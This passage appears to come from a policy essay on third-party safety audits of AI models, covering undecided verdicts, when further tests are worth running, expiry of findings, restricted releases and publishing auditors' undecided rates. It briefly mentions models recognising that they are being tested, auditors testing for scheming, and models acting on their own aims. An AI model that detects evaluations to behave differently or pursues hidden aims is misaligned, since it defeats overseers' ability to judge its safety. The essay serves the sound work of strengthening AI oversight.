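Requiring a reason for each undecided result takes little work and makes the other measures possible. The report should name the problem (too few trials, say, or no positive control) and give the figures behind it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to explain their reasoning for each conclusion in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could repeat the key steps and reach a similar view. A regulator could then send a sample of undecided reports to a second auditor and ask whether the evidence supported either claim.

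An auditor's reasons for an undecided result can turn into stock phrases. "Present methods are limited" is true of every audit, so it could justify an undecided result in any of them. The company may also influence the wording, because a fair process lets it see a draft and correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the company's responses and including them in the final record where appropriate. If the record also kept each version of the verdict, an oversight body could see when "shown unsafe" had become "undecided" after a meeting with the company, and check what new evidence the company had brought.

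A required next test is worth more, provided that its result could change the decision. Without more evidence, a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay would withhold the model with a 2 percent chance of being unsafe. The expected loss would be 0.98 of a needless delay. If a further test would flag 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a clean result would lower the chance of danger to about 0.2 percent, and the regulator could allow release. Following the test would reduce the expected loss to about 0.3, with 0.2 from unsafe models that pass and 0.1 from safe ones wrongly flagged. The test is worth running if the burden of running it is less than about 0.7 of a needless delay.

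A test that flagged 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones would be useless here. Even a clean result would leave the chance of danger at 1.3 percent, still too high for release, so the regulator would withhold the model whatever the result. An auditor who recommends a further test should therefore say what the regulator would do after each possible result, because a test only adds expense if every result leads to the same decision.

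For models close to a threshold, the natural next step may be to repeat the decisive test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends replication when a developer reports that its model narrowly missed a dangerous level of ability. Other companies' experience suggests that outsiders sometimes find errors in the original procedure, or find that a small change in the prompt alters the score. If the original test was too easy or the model recognised it as a test, repeating it helps little, and the next test has to use a different method.

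Someone also has to pay for the test and set a deadline. A developer that wants to sell its model but can't until the question is settled will usually do both. If the model can be sold in the meantime, the developer would have no reason to finish the test unless a regulator could suspend sales when the deadline passes.

An expiry date keeps people from relying on a result after its evidence is out of date. Brundage and colleagues would accept a fixed period of validity instead of conclusions that lapse after a material change. The code of practice combines the two approaches. A company must update its report when, for example, the model gets new tools, a serious incident occurs or better tests appear. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model is unchanged, counts as similarly safe or safer, or will be replaced by a more capable one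 within a month.

The consequence of an undecided result expiring matters more than the expiry date. If the developer may release the product once the result expires, it can simply wait. If the product is banned instead, users could lose a harmless product because an auditor fell behind. A sensible rule might return the case to the regulator with a short extension, and allow further extensions only if somebody produces new evidence.

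A developer can also release a successor to a model within six months. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and published the system card for its successor in September, so people could have forgotten an undecided question about the first model before anyone answered it. The question should pass to the successor unless the developer can show that the newer model differs in the relevant way. The code has a similar rule for models that a company accepted because they resembled a "safe reference model". If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable one or put the model that relied on it through the full process.

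### When does a restricted release make sense?

A restricted release gives the regulator a choice between waiting and full release. The code of practice mentions limiting a model to vetted users at first, expanding access gradually and keeping its weights private. Suppose a restriction would cut the harm from an unsafe model by nine-tenths and the cost of delaying a safe one by seven-tenths. With a 2 percent chance of danger, the expected costs are:

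| Decision | Unsafe release costs 100 times as much as delay | Unsafe release costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Restricted release | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Withhold | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Restriction has the lowest expected loss when the possible harm is very large, and full release still has the lowest when the harm is smaller. The choice depends on how much harm the restriction prevents. If it only halved the harm, its expected loss at the higher ratio would be about 1.29, and the regulator should withhold the model.

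Halving the number of users would roughly halve the harm from many small errors, such as bad medical advice. It might do almost nothing to prevent a harm that needs only one capable attacker, because that attacker would try hard to become a user. For that kind of risk, vetting users matters more than limiting their number. If the danger is that the model will act on its own aims, neither measure helps unless something outside the model limits what it can do.

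A pilot also supplies evidence. Ten thousand ordinary requests with no harmful result would show that the model rarely does harm in that use, but would reveal little about deliberate misuse if no approved customer attempted it. The regulator should therefore combine a pilot with continued attacks by testers, and set the conditions for wider release before either begins. Without such conditions, a pilot could go on for years, with the number of approved users rising each month, until the restriction kept almost no one out.

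### Should regulators publish how often each auditor is undecided?

Publishing how often each auditor returns an undecided finding would expose anyone who almost never reached a verdict. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that lists each company's policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions. They also propose an oversight body to inspect audits and withdraw credentials, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Such a body could easily count each auditor's undecided findings.

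Auditors' undecided rates would be hard to interpret for some time. If an auditor is undecided in 4 of its first 10 audits, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 70 percent. Counting individual claims instead of whole audits would give a larger sample, but findings from the same audit are often correlated, because a lack of access or a weak test can affect many of them. The rates also depend on the kind of work an auditor does. An auditor that specialises in testing for scheming will probably be undecided more often than one that checks whether a filter blocks known attacks, so ranking auditors by these rates would make the specialist look overcautious.

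Publishing how often each auditor returns "undecided" could also change the verdicts. Auditors who want to seem decisive might report "shown safe" or "shown unsafe" when the evidence is inconclusive, which would defeat the purpose of a third outcome. Regulators can reduce this temptation by also publishing how often a second auditor agreed that the evidence was inconclusive, and how often the auditor was right about models whose abilities were already known. Good results on both would suggest that an auditor's high rate of "undecided" verdicts is due to inconclusive evidence rather than poor auditing.
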